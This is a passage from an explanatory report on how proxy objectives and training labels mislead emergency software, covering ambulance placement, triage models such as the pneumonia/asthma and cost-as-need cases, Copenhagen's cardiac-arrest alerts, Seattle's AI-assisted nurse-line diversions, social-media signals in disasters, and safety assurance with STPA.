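| Score that the software maximised, all patients | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| The same score, critical patients only | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Survival in the simulation, all patients | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Survival in the simulation, critical patients | 17.8% | 16.2% |

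The score rose without an increase in simulated survival. The software had used the average travel time for each trip and ignored the variation. If an ambulance took 14 minutes on average to reach an address, the software counted every emergency patient there as saved, although traffic would make some ambulances take more than 15 minutes.

Palmer and colleagues think the truth lies between the two measures. They relied on the optimised score for the rest of the study because the simulation's travel-time variation was a rough assumption. That is a fair reason to distrust the simulation, but setting the simulation aside leaves no independent evidence that the new plan would save more critical patients at present demand.

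The study did influence one decision. Managers had considered spreading ambulances evenly over the city in a grid, but dropped the idea after the simulation. Two such plans gave mean response times of 22 and 24 minutes, against 18 for the current plan. The grid plans also had about ten fewer ambulances and no motorbikes, so the comparison does not show how much of the delay came from the layout.

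The argument for adding motorbikes to an ambulance fleet is that three cost about as much as one ambulance. At equal cost, mixed fleets had shorter mean response times and higher expected survival among critical patients than ambulance-only fleets. But they had fewer ambulances, so more callers found none available.

### How critical-care dispatchers decide

All these models assume that someone can say what a good dispatch is. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studies a team for whom that is difficult. Nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day reach the Welsh ambulance control centre at Cwmbran. A clinician and an allocator there pick out an average of 15 incidents a day for teams that can provide intensive care at the scene.

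The staff first decide which calls on the list to open, then which of those to investigate by listening in or contacting the scene, and finally whether to send a team. None of these steps has a fixed threshold. On a quiet day the staff can open more calls, so a borderline case gets a closer look than it would on a busy one. They also rely on knowledge that isn't in any database, such as when each team is likely to be free.

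Past records are a poor guide to which decisions were right. They show whether a team gave critical care, but they do not distinguish a patient who died before the team could treat them from one who never needed that care. Patients the hub missed are even harder to find. A survival function would not fill these gaps, because it assumes the patient's condition is known.

The staff wanted software to help only with choosing which calls to open. A clinician who heard a baby crying in the background of a call about a choking child would immediately ask whether that was the patient, and the staff doubted that software could follow up such a clue. Wilson and colleagues plan to add a simple score to the call list. They observed one specialist hub. Ordinary dispatchers, who must send help to nearly everyone, may want something different.

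### Patients without a survival curve

Survival functions and the eight-minute target both rest mainly on evidence about cardiac arrest. Erkut and colleagues report that chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems together made up only 17% of top-priority calls in Calgary in 2004. They suggest adding survival curves for other conditions as research produces them. Until then, a planner can apply the cardiac-arrest curve to everyone, which exaggerates the value of speed for many patients, or count only cardiac arrests, which leaves the other patients out of the objective.

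Even for cardiac arrest the curves differ, giving 20% and 6% at eight minutes. One reason is that the Ontario study included all treated cardiac arrests, while the data behind the other curve covered only patients with a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. Another is the starting point for measuring time, because the heart stops before anyone calls and researchers usually have to guess how long before. A study in casinos avoided this problem by using security video to time collapses. It found that 74% of patients survived if they received a shock within three minutes of collapsing, and 49% if it came later.

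Planners may not need to know the exact level of survival, because the best ambulance sites depend on how survival changes with time. Erkut and colleagues got the same Edmonton sites from three survival curves, but this is weaker support than it seems because one curve was half of another, and halving every patient's chance of survival cannot change which plan is best.

### Rural patients

Maximising the number of survivors favours densely populated areas. Palmer and colleagues observe that coverage models can give isolated patients more than their share of ambulances, while survival models can leave them out entirely. Many services compromise by setting different response-time limits for different types of area. Erkut and colleagues report that the most common North American standards are to reach 90% of calls within 9 minutes in towns, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness.

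Equal access is hard to argue against in principle, but giving everyone the same response time means spending more per life saved where people are scattered. Its defenders reply that a person's claim to an ambulance should not depend on how many people live nearby.

A constraint can protect the smaller place, but it may reduce the total number of survivors. In the example of the two towns, if the service must reach the smaller town within 12 minutes, the station has to move 6 minutes out of the larger town. Survival in the smaller town rises from 6% to 13%, but expected survivors across both towns fall from 4.41 to 2.64, because ten patients wait six minutes longer so that one can be reached sooner.

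Some planners instead measure inequality directly, for example with the Gini index of individual response times, which is zero when everyone waits equally long. The index cannot be the only objective, because a plan that made every patient wait 20 minutes would score perfectly.

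## Triage and emergency-call models

Placement and dispatch models take each patient's urgency as given. A triage model estimates that urgency from the information available when the patient arrives or calls, so that staff can decide who gets help first.

### How the label sets the objective

Developers train a triage model on records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age, pulse and main complaint, and a *label*, which the model learns to predict. The label might be death within 30 days, hospital admission or the priority level a nurse chose.

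Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. A common penalty for a poor fit is *log loss*. If a fraction *f* of similar patients had the outcome and the model gives them all a probability *p*, the average penalty is:

−*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* equals *f*. A well-trained model therefore predicts how often the label occurred among similar past patients, given the care they received. The label sets the objective, and training includes no check that the label means the same as urgency.

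Staff also need a threshold for acting on the prediction. If missing a sick patient is 20 times as bad as giving priority to someone who didn't need it, staff should prioritise anyone whose predicted probability of being sick exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Lowering the threshold will catch more of the patients whom the model ranks slightly too low, but it will do little for patients whom the label makes look healthy.

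### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, from an American project in the 1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted deaths best. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

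The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. An invented example shows how this misleads a model:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Would die with ordinary care | 20% | 11% |
| Care received | Intensive | Ordinary |
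| Recorded deaths | 6% | 11% |

The model learns the bottom row and ranks the asthma patients as safer. If a hospital used that ranking to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the treatment that made them look safe, and at least 20% of them might die.

For the asthma patients, predicting 6% gives an average log loss of 0.23, while predicting 20%, the answer a triage nurse needs, gives a higher loss of 0.31. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Those patients received the same special care, so the asthma rule would improve the test score.

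Nobody was harmed, because the team judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. They could have deleted the asthma rule, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that the rules had not revealed and that they had no way to see.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can inspect. It adds together a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. On data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients, it predicted deaths about as well as less readable methods. It also assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. A doctor who sees this pattern in a curve can set the curve to zero or redraw it.

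This repair depends on a doctor recognising that the curve is wrong. Asthma is an easy case because the claim is absurd. A history of chest pain is harder, since nobody can tell from the curve how much of the effect comes from faster treatment. Even the explanation for asthma is a judgement based on how hospitals worked, though a very plausible one.

Changing the label to count either death or intensive care as a bad outcome would make the asthma patients look high-risk. But the model would then learn doctors' past habits in sending patients to intensive care, including any that did not help patients.

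### When cost stood in for need

Good care made sick patients look well in the asthma case, and Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that a lack of care can do the same. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, they studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for a chronic-illness programme, which offered dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programme did not handle emergencies.

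The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Care for sick people generally costs more, so cost is a reasonable first estimate of need, and insurers already record it. The software did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the risk scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

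The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If two patients each have five conditions, and one's care costs $8,000 and the other's $6,200, a perfect cost predictor ranks the first higher. Spending can be lower because patients have trouble getting to a doctor, trust the health system less, or receive different treatment from doctors.

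Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

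This is unusually strong evidence about a label, because the researchers could compare the proxy with detailed health records and then replace it. The evidence shows who the software selected, but not how many people became sicker because they missed the programme. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

### Labels in emergency departments

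Emergency departments offer several possible labels, and each one hides a different group of patients.

| Label | Patients whom it can misrepresent |
|---|---|
| Nurse's triage level | Those whom nurses tend to misjudge |
| Hospital admission | Those whom doctors wrongly sent home |
| Critical care | Those who needed it when the unit was full |
| Death | Those whom prompt treatment saved |

Admission also depends on hospital policy. For example, a model trained on English admissions under the four-hour emergency department target would partly learn which patients had waited nearly four hours.

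The nurse's level is convenient because every patient has one. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (needs little beyond an examination). *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared these levels with the care patients then received in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian departments. Nurses had given 3.3% of patients too low a priority (under-triage) and 28.9% too high a priority (over-triage).

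Nurses identified only 66% of patients with high-acuity illness. The overall under-triage rate was low, at 3.3%, because most patients were not seriously ill. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged. A model trained to imitate nurses would tend to reproduce these errors.

The same problem affects tests that score a model against recorded triage levels. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, gave GPT-4 the notes on pairs of patients with different triage levels and asked which patient was more urgent. It agreed with the recorded levels in 89% of 10,000 pairs, and any disagreement counted as a mistake by GPT-4, even if the nurse had triaged the patients wrongly.

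A model trained on patients' later outcomes may correct some of a nurse's triage decisions. Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage*, trained a model on 172,726 visits to predict critical care (defined to include death in hospital), an emergency procedure or admission. Nurses had put most patients in level 3, the middle level, and the model identified about a tenth of that group as needing higher priority. Of those, 6.2% later had critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients overall. Because the study used records of past visits, it could not show whether a higher priority would have helped these patients.

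*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compares visits before and after three American departments introduced software with similar labels into routine use. Afterwards, nurses' triage levels matched patients' later outcomes more closely, and patients moved through the departments faster. No department was randomly assigned to go without the software, so other changes during the same period could explain part of the improvement.

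In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health product, which people can consult before they reach a hospital, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The label for each case was the level of care that doctors considered right. The product handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies overall. These included cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for which it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Doctors wrote the cases to probe the product's limits, so 52% is not an estimate of the rate among ordinary users. The results apply to the product as it was in early 2026.

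### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

The same task is harder on an emergency call because the dispatcher can't see the patient. Corti, a Danish company, developed software that analyses a call as it happens and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The label was close to the outcome that mattered, because ambulance records could confirm whether the patient had been in cardiac arrest.

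Copenhagen's emergency service tested the software in a randomised trial, which Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The software processed 169,049 calls in 2018 and 2019. It recognised 85% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without its help recognised 77.5%. But it raised false alarms on 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for the dispatchers.

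Those rates imply that roughly 66 calls in every 10,000 involved a cardiac arrest. In that many calls, the results would be:

| | Arrests recognised | Arrests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 56 | 10 | 258 |
| Dispatchers | 51 | 15 | 40 |

The software would identify five more cardiac arrests but raise more than 200 extra false alarms. That could be worthwhile, because giving CPR instructions for someone who doesn't need them usually does less harm than failing to give them for someone in cardiac arrest.

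The trial was designed to test whether the alerts helped dispatchers. The software flagged 5,242 calls as suspected cardiac arrests and displayed an alert on the dispatcher's screen for a random half of them, with none for the rest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed arrests with an alert and 90.5% of the 336 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alerts did not make recognition measurably faster either.

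Alerts could do little to improve results on those calls, because dispatchers who received no alert missed only 32 of the 336 arrests that the software flagged. This suggests that people and software had trouble with the same callers. Only about one alert in eight was correct, which may also have led dispatchers to discount the alerts.

With so few confirmed arrests, the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven percentage points, so it doesn't prove that alerts are useless. But a developer who reported only the 85% would have given a misleading picture of what the software did for patients.

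### Software on Seattle's 911 calls

Corti first analysed Seattle calls to test its detection of cardiac arrest, and in 2019 it signed a data-sharing agreement with the city's fire department. The department then used Corti's software for a different purpose, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). In December 2023 the software began showing prompts to dispatchers during live calls.

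The software analyses every medical 911 call, and these prompts flag the ones it classes as suitable for a nurse line, rather than warning that a patient is sicker than they seem. On the nurse line, a nurse handles the patient and no ambulance leaves straight away, so an error can delay help for someone who needed an ambulance. A false alarm in Copenhagen instead sent help towards someone who didn't need it.

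Seattle's nurse line opened in February 2022 to reduce the strain on ambulances and hospitals. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. Nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, order an ambulance or send a ride-share car. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* mentions roughly 7,400 transferred calls, and nurses sent ride-share cars for some of them.

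When the line opened, the city also changed AMR's contract, which had generally required ambulances to arrive within set times or incur penalties. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the new terms exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from both the time standards and the tracking. Each diversion therefore removes a patient from the city's response-time figures, however long the patient then waits.

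#### How the department measured success

The main published result was the number of calls diverted. In a 2024 press release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%.

Neither figure measures whether the software chose the right calls. If dispatchers used to divert 100 calls a month and now divert 132, the increase is 32% whether the extra 32 callers all had minor problems or several needed an ambulance. To tell the difference, the department would need to know what happened to the callers afterwards, and it told Beekman that it had no figures on patient outcomes to share.

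The department had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, since some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He nevertheless said the department had validated the system and the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. By September 2026 the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, though officials gave no details.

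#### Whether anyone came to harm

The case that drew attention to the nurse line predates the prompts. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with knee pain too severe for her to stand. The fire department transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 several more times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which settled in the summer of 2026.

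Her death is evidence about the nurse line and the missing time limit, but not about the software, which had no part in her call. Nobody has publicly shown that a prompt led to a patient's injury or death. But the city does not track how long callers wait once a nurse has ordered an ambulance, so it has no good way to detect such cases, and the lack of known ones is only weak reassurance.

#### The warning from 2019

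In a 2019 memo, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that AI used on medical calls could treat some callers unfairly. She recommended ways to reduce the risk and advised the department to plan on sharing details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias (EMS1's *Tech officer*, 2026). Her advice seems to have had almost no effect. Experts now want the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation (EMS1's *Tech officer*, 2026).

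*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) soon gave that concern some support. It reported that five leading commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Corti's software was not among them, and speech recognition has improved since. The department has published no comparison, so it is unknown whether Seattle's prompts are less accurate for some callers.

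Callers could not raise the problem themselves because the department did not confirm the live prompts until late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking. The department had also never put the software through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance requires for some technologies. It was much more open about its trial of a later Corti product, which transcribes ambulance crews' conversations with patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the transcription and to leave it off if they object.

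#### The department's reply

The fire department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says the same and adds that the increase in diversions followed the department's protocols. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that calls were rising quickly while the number of crews was limited, which is a serious argument for diverting minor cases.

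Human control is less reassuring when a dispatcher who wrongly accepts a prompt will rarely hear what happened to the caller. The department credited the prompts with a 32% rise in diversions, so by its own account they change decisions.

KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time limits. As of September 2026, these were still proposals. AMR, which signed a new five-year contract in 2025, would have to agree to any change, and Scoggins said the department had not yet asked. Some other cities with nurse lines already track these waits and set time standards, according to Beekman.

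### How many 911 centres use AI

Seattle was an early adopter, but interest has spread. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure combines centres that rely on AI with those only considering it, so it doesn't measure how many use AI on live calls. It is also based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals, some of whom may work at the same centre. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

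## Online attention as a guide to need in disasters

A triage model can assess only people who arrive or call. After an earthquake or a hurricane, many of those who need help can do neither, so responders look for other signs of where they are. One sign is online attention, meaning posts, shares and reports from the affected area. Software can count these within minutes, long before anyone has counted the injured, and responders then use the count as a proxy for need. The main danger is that help goes to the places with the most posts even when other places need it more.

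### From posts to a priority list

The usual process has five steps:

1. **Collection.** Software gathers posts that contain chosen keywords, carry a location in the affected area or come from accounts linked to local people.
2. **Sorting.** A classifier discards irrelevant posts and labels the rest, for example as reports of damage or requests for supplies.
3. **Location.** The software maps each post from its coordinates or from place names in the text.
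4. **Counting.** It adds up the posts in each district, often per resident or relative to the usual number.
5. **Ranking.** It lists the districts with the highest counts, or the posts with the most useful detail, for staff to read.

Sorting matters because much of the attention comes from people who are not in danger. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) reports that in a Japanese earthquake, tweets from affected areas contained more warnings and requests for help, while distant users mostly expressed concern and condolences. If the count includes shares, one dramatic photograph shared 1,000 times by strangers can outweigh 900 separate reports.

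Responders use this kind of information. Volunteers' online maps helped relief workers after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the American Red Cross and the United Nations have monitored social media, and some local emergency managers search hashtags by hand. New York City comes closest to allocating help by report, using residents' reports to its 311 non-emergency line to decide where to clear debris and blocked drains after storms.

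None of these systems appears to send help automatically. There is good evidence for the separate parts of this risk, but no well-documented case of people dying because software ranked a district last for its lack of online posts.

### How news coverage moved American disaster relief

The best evidence that attention can redirect relief comes from television. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people while American networks were covering a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not report the storm, and its victims got no American government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later, the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

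Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage affects U.S. disaster relief, using about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would mislead, because the worst disasters attract both coverage and aid. They therefore used the Olympic Games, which take up time on the evening news without changing how severe a foreign disaster is.

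They also measured how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories in the 40 days after each disaster. When those stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of American relief by about 3. If lost coverage explains the lost relief, roughly three in four of the disasters that lost coverage to other news would have received relief had they been covered, and went without it because they were not.

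The full estimate, which uses both measures, is that news coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, but the margin of error includes 20. This estimate applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance by at most about 16 points. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

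The Olympics might also distract officials directly. Dropping the four summer Games that caused political disputes left the result unchanged, which makes that explanation less likely.

Some kinds of disaster are much less newsworthy than others. The table shows how many deaths each kind needed to have the same chance of news coverage as a volcanic disaster with one death, other things being equal.

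| Disaster | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Storm | 280 |
| Flood | 674 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The order is more reliable than the exact numbers. The data include only 38 food shortages, and changing that estimate by one standard error would multiply or divide the last figure by about five. The study's introduction gives 40,000 as the figure for drought, but the detailed results show that it is for food shortages. A disaster in Africa also needed 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe.

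Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar slant in more recent coverage. Across 135 million articles from 466 news sources since 2016, foreign coverage heavily favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. Editors and officials made all these choices, so the results show that relief can follow attention even when trained staff make the decision, but not what ranking software would do.

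### Hurricane Sandy on Twitter

Whether that is harmful depends on how closely attention matches need. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity*, compared Twitter activity in 50 American metropolitan areas before, during and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. People in areas closer to the storm's path posted more about it, and areas with more activity per person also had more economic damage per person. The researchers report that the findings held for a wide range of other disasters.

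According to *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* (2022), however, one earlier study of Sandy found that tweets increased in mildly damaged places but decreased in more heavily damaged ones. Another found that socially vulnerable communities were under-represented on Twitter even before the storm.

Both patterns can occur in the same storm. In a metropolitan area of millions, enough people keep their power and phone signal to post about the damage, while few posts come from the worst-hit streets. A count of posts could therefore identify the right city but the wrong neighbourhood. Economic damage is also a poor guide to who needs rescuing, because it is higher where property is expensive.

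The gap is probably wider where fewer people are online. When Cyclone Amphan struck West Bengal in 2020, internet penetration there was 29% by the most recent figures, and 72% of India's rural internet users were men, according to *Narratives and Needs* (2020). A map of posts from such a region would mostly reflect the needs of a minority.

### Two districts

Ranking districts by their number of online posts can badly misjudge need. In an invented example, District A has 200 casualties, but only 120 posts get out because its phone network has failed. District B has 20 casualties, working phones and 600 posts. Past disasters in this example suggest that a district with working phones produces about 30 posts per casualty.

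| Ranking method | District A | District B | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 120 | 600 | B |
| Posts ÷ 30 | 4 | 20 | B |
| Posts ÷ 30, allowing for 2% of A's posts getting out | 200 | 20 | A |
| Casualties | 200 | 20 | A |

Dividing by the usual reporting rate does not help, because the disaster changed that rate. The correction has to account for the network failure. A rough estimate is enough, since A goes first as long as the planner believes that fewer than 20% of its posts are getting out. If the network fails completely, however, no posts get out of A, and multiplying zero by any correction gives zero rather than 200.

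A network failure can make a devastated district look calm by keeping people there from posting online, much as evacuation made burning streets look fast to navigation software. Even a perfect casualty count would only approximate need, because it includes people who have already died.

### Estimating what nobody reported

To correct for reporting, planners have to separate places with few problems from places where people report few of them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, did this with duplicate reports to city services in New York and Chicago. The first report of a fallen tree proves that the problem exists. From then until an inspector arrives, the number of further reports indicates how readily people there report such things:

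reporting rate = further reports ÷ total days between first report and inspection

Suppose ten fallen trees attract 20 further reports over a combined 40 days. That is 0.5 reports per tree per day, so the first report of a newly fallen tree would take an average of two days. With 10 further reports, it would take an average of four days.

In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that a typical hazardous tree problem took 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. Reporting rates were generally higher where incomes were higher or where more residents were white or had degrees. Inspection and repair added further delays, so the city typically resolved the highest-risk problems within 2 days of occurring in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens.

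The method relies on witnesses reporting independently of one another, so it works better for a tree blocking a road than for someone trapped in a flat. A reporting rate estimated from ordinary weeks would also be too high for a district whose phones had just failed.

Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used neighbouring areas instead. Floods cluster, so a silent area surrounded by reports has probably flooded too. If the neighbours' reports suggest an 80% chance of flooding and residents report only a quarter of floods, the chance that a silent area has flooded is:

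(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 75%

If residents reported 90% of floods, the same silence would lower the chance to 29%.

Researchers fitted a model to the first few hours of New York's street-flood reports after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts had reported. The model was better than simpler ones at predicting which tracts would report later, and it spread inspections more evenly across racial and income groups. But later reports are an imperfect test, because a flooded tract where nobody ever reports counts as dry.

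### Language models on crisis posts

Better sorting can help staff find urgent messages, but it cannot reveal needs that nobody posted about. In *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) tested seven small language models that can run on a laptop without an internet connection. The models sorted 77,484 human-labelled tweets from 19 disasters into ten categories.

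The best model overall had an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1 on reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 on requests for urgent needs. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the relevant posts and few irrelevant ones. One of the weaker models found 82% of the urgent requests, but only 9% of the posts it put in that category belonged there. Larger models may do better. Molek and colleagues cite a 2025 test of language models on crisis posts in which performance varied with model size.

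They then ranked posts by how many of six facts each one stated, such as the location, what people needed and how many needed it. Of 1,651 requests for help, only 18 stated four facts and none stated more. One model found 16 of those 18 while passing on 97 posts for staff to read. People had already sorted these posts into the right category, though, so a system that also had to do the sorting would probably miss more.

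The ranking is also a new proxy. A trapped person with a dying phone who types "help" scores zero, while a bystander who describes the street, the flood and the blocked road scores higher. Molek and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that a high-scoring post is useful to responders. Their method also does not combine several incomplete posts about the same place.

Test design can also inflate these models' scores. *CrisisFake* (2026) warns that if posts from one disaster appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by memorising place names and hashtags. A fair test uses posts from a disaster that is not in the training data.

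### Looking for the silent districts

One remedy is to treat it as a warning when people in an area suddenly stop posting. In Georgia Tech's *Silence to Sound* (2018), the engineer John Taylor asks about "areas where people are saying nothing where they were before". His team later analysed more than 1.1 million tweets from nine cities in the 2017 hurricane season. Infrastructure damage correlated more strongly with a measure of both rises and falls in activity than with a measure of rises alone.

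If district A normally produces 1,500 posts a day, its 120 posts are a fall of 92%. If B normally produces 400, its 600 are a rise of 50%. A system that flags only rises would pick B, while one that flags any large change would put A first. But people also stop posting because they have evacuated safely or lost power without being hurt, so a sharp fall is a reason to check a district but doesn't measure its casualties. It is also of little use in places where hardly anyone posted before.

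Combining sources can narrow down why no posts are coming from an area. *Social Media Data Analysis and Feedback for Advanced Disaster Risk Management* (2018) recommends analysing posts together with surveys, satellite data or models. A power company's outage map could distinguish a blackout from an evacuation, and a flood model could show whether the streets were likely to be under water.

Photographs can also be used to measure the hazard instead of producing another count. FloodVision, described in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (2025), estimates water depth using a model that handles both images and text. On 654 photographs from the public, its average error was 8.75 centimetres, compared with 15.62 for the same kind of model without the added knowledge. One photograph of deep water could then be given more weight than 100 of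 a puddle, but this still depends on someone being there to take the photograph.

Survey teams can assess a district even if nobody there posts online. *Narratives and Needs* recommends using tweets only to supplement work on the ground. New York's parks department was similarly considering extra tree inspections in neighbourhoods that report slowly, and priority for the problems that probably began earliest. In a disaster, a team checking a silent district is unavailable for known emergencies. A service with ten teams might reserve two for silent districts, however many posts come from elsewhere.

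## Safety assurance and the choice of objective

A disaster service that reserves teams for silent districts has recognised in advance that counting posts leaves people out. *Safety assurance*, the work of showing before and during use that a system is acceptably safe, turns such foresight into a procedure. It often produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

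Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification is right. If a specification requires the lowest mean wait and does not mention casualties, dispatch software can pass verification even if it sends its only crew to a sprained ankle before a cardiac arrest.

### Where assurance could catch a wrong objective

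Assurance usually has six steps. The table applies them to that dispatch software.

| Step | What the team might write | Would it expose the wrong objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | "Assign ambulances to calls" | Not unless the team also says what a good assignment is |
| List hazards | "A patient in cardiac arrest waits while the crew treats a minor injury" | Yes, if the team considers software that works as designed |
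| Set safety requirements | "Send the first crew to a suspected arrest" | Yes, if the requirement comes from the hazard and not from the existing software |
| Gather evidence | "We replayed a month of past calls" | Not if the team measures only the mean wait |
| Argue the safety case | "The software is safe because it meets its requirements" | Only if a reviewer asks where the requirements came from |
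| Monitor in service | "We compare waits and deaths by type of emergency" | Yes, but only after patients have waited |

Most of this depends on the list of hazards, because the later steps mainly check what is on it. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, a common way to draw up the list, analysts take each component in turn and ask what would happen if it broke. That would find a crashed server or an outdated map, but it can easily miss the ankle patient, because the crew can be sent there first even when every component is working.

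### STPA at a junction

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find dangers in a system, including those that arise when every part works. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of what each controller controls and what information it gets back, and examine each control action for four ways it could be unsafe.

At the junction in the section on traffic signals, for example, the controller minimises vehicle delay by picking a 120-second cycle, which can keep a pedestrian waiting for 113 seconds.

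The loss to prevent is a pedestrian's death or injury, and the hazard is a person on the crossing while the main road has a green light. The control action is to stop traffic on the main road and show the walk signal.

| How the action can be unsafe | At the junction |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | No car arrives on the side road, so the main road stays green and a pedestrian crosses anyway |
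| The controller takes it in the wrong situation | The walk signal starts while a lorry is still clearing the junction |
| The controller takes it too late | The walk signal starts after the pedestrian has given up and stepped out |
| The controller ends it too soon | The main road turns green while a slow walker is still crossing |

The fixed clearance times in the roadside cabinet solve the problem of the lorry, and also that of the slow walker if the assumed walking speed is right. The other two problems come from the objective. The diagram would show that the controller receives information from vehicle detectors but none from the kerb, so the missing variable is how long each pedestrian has waited.

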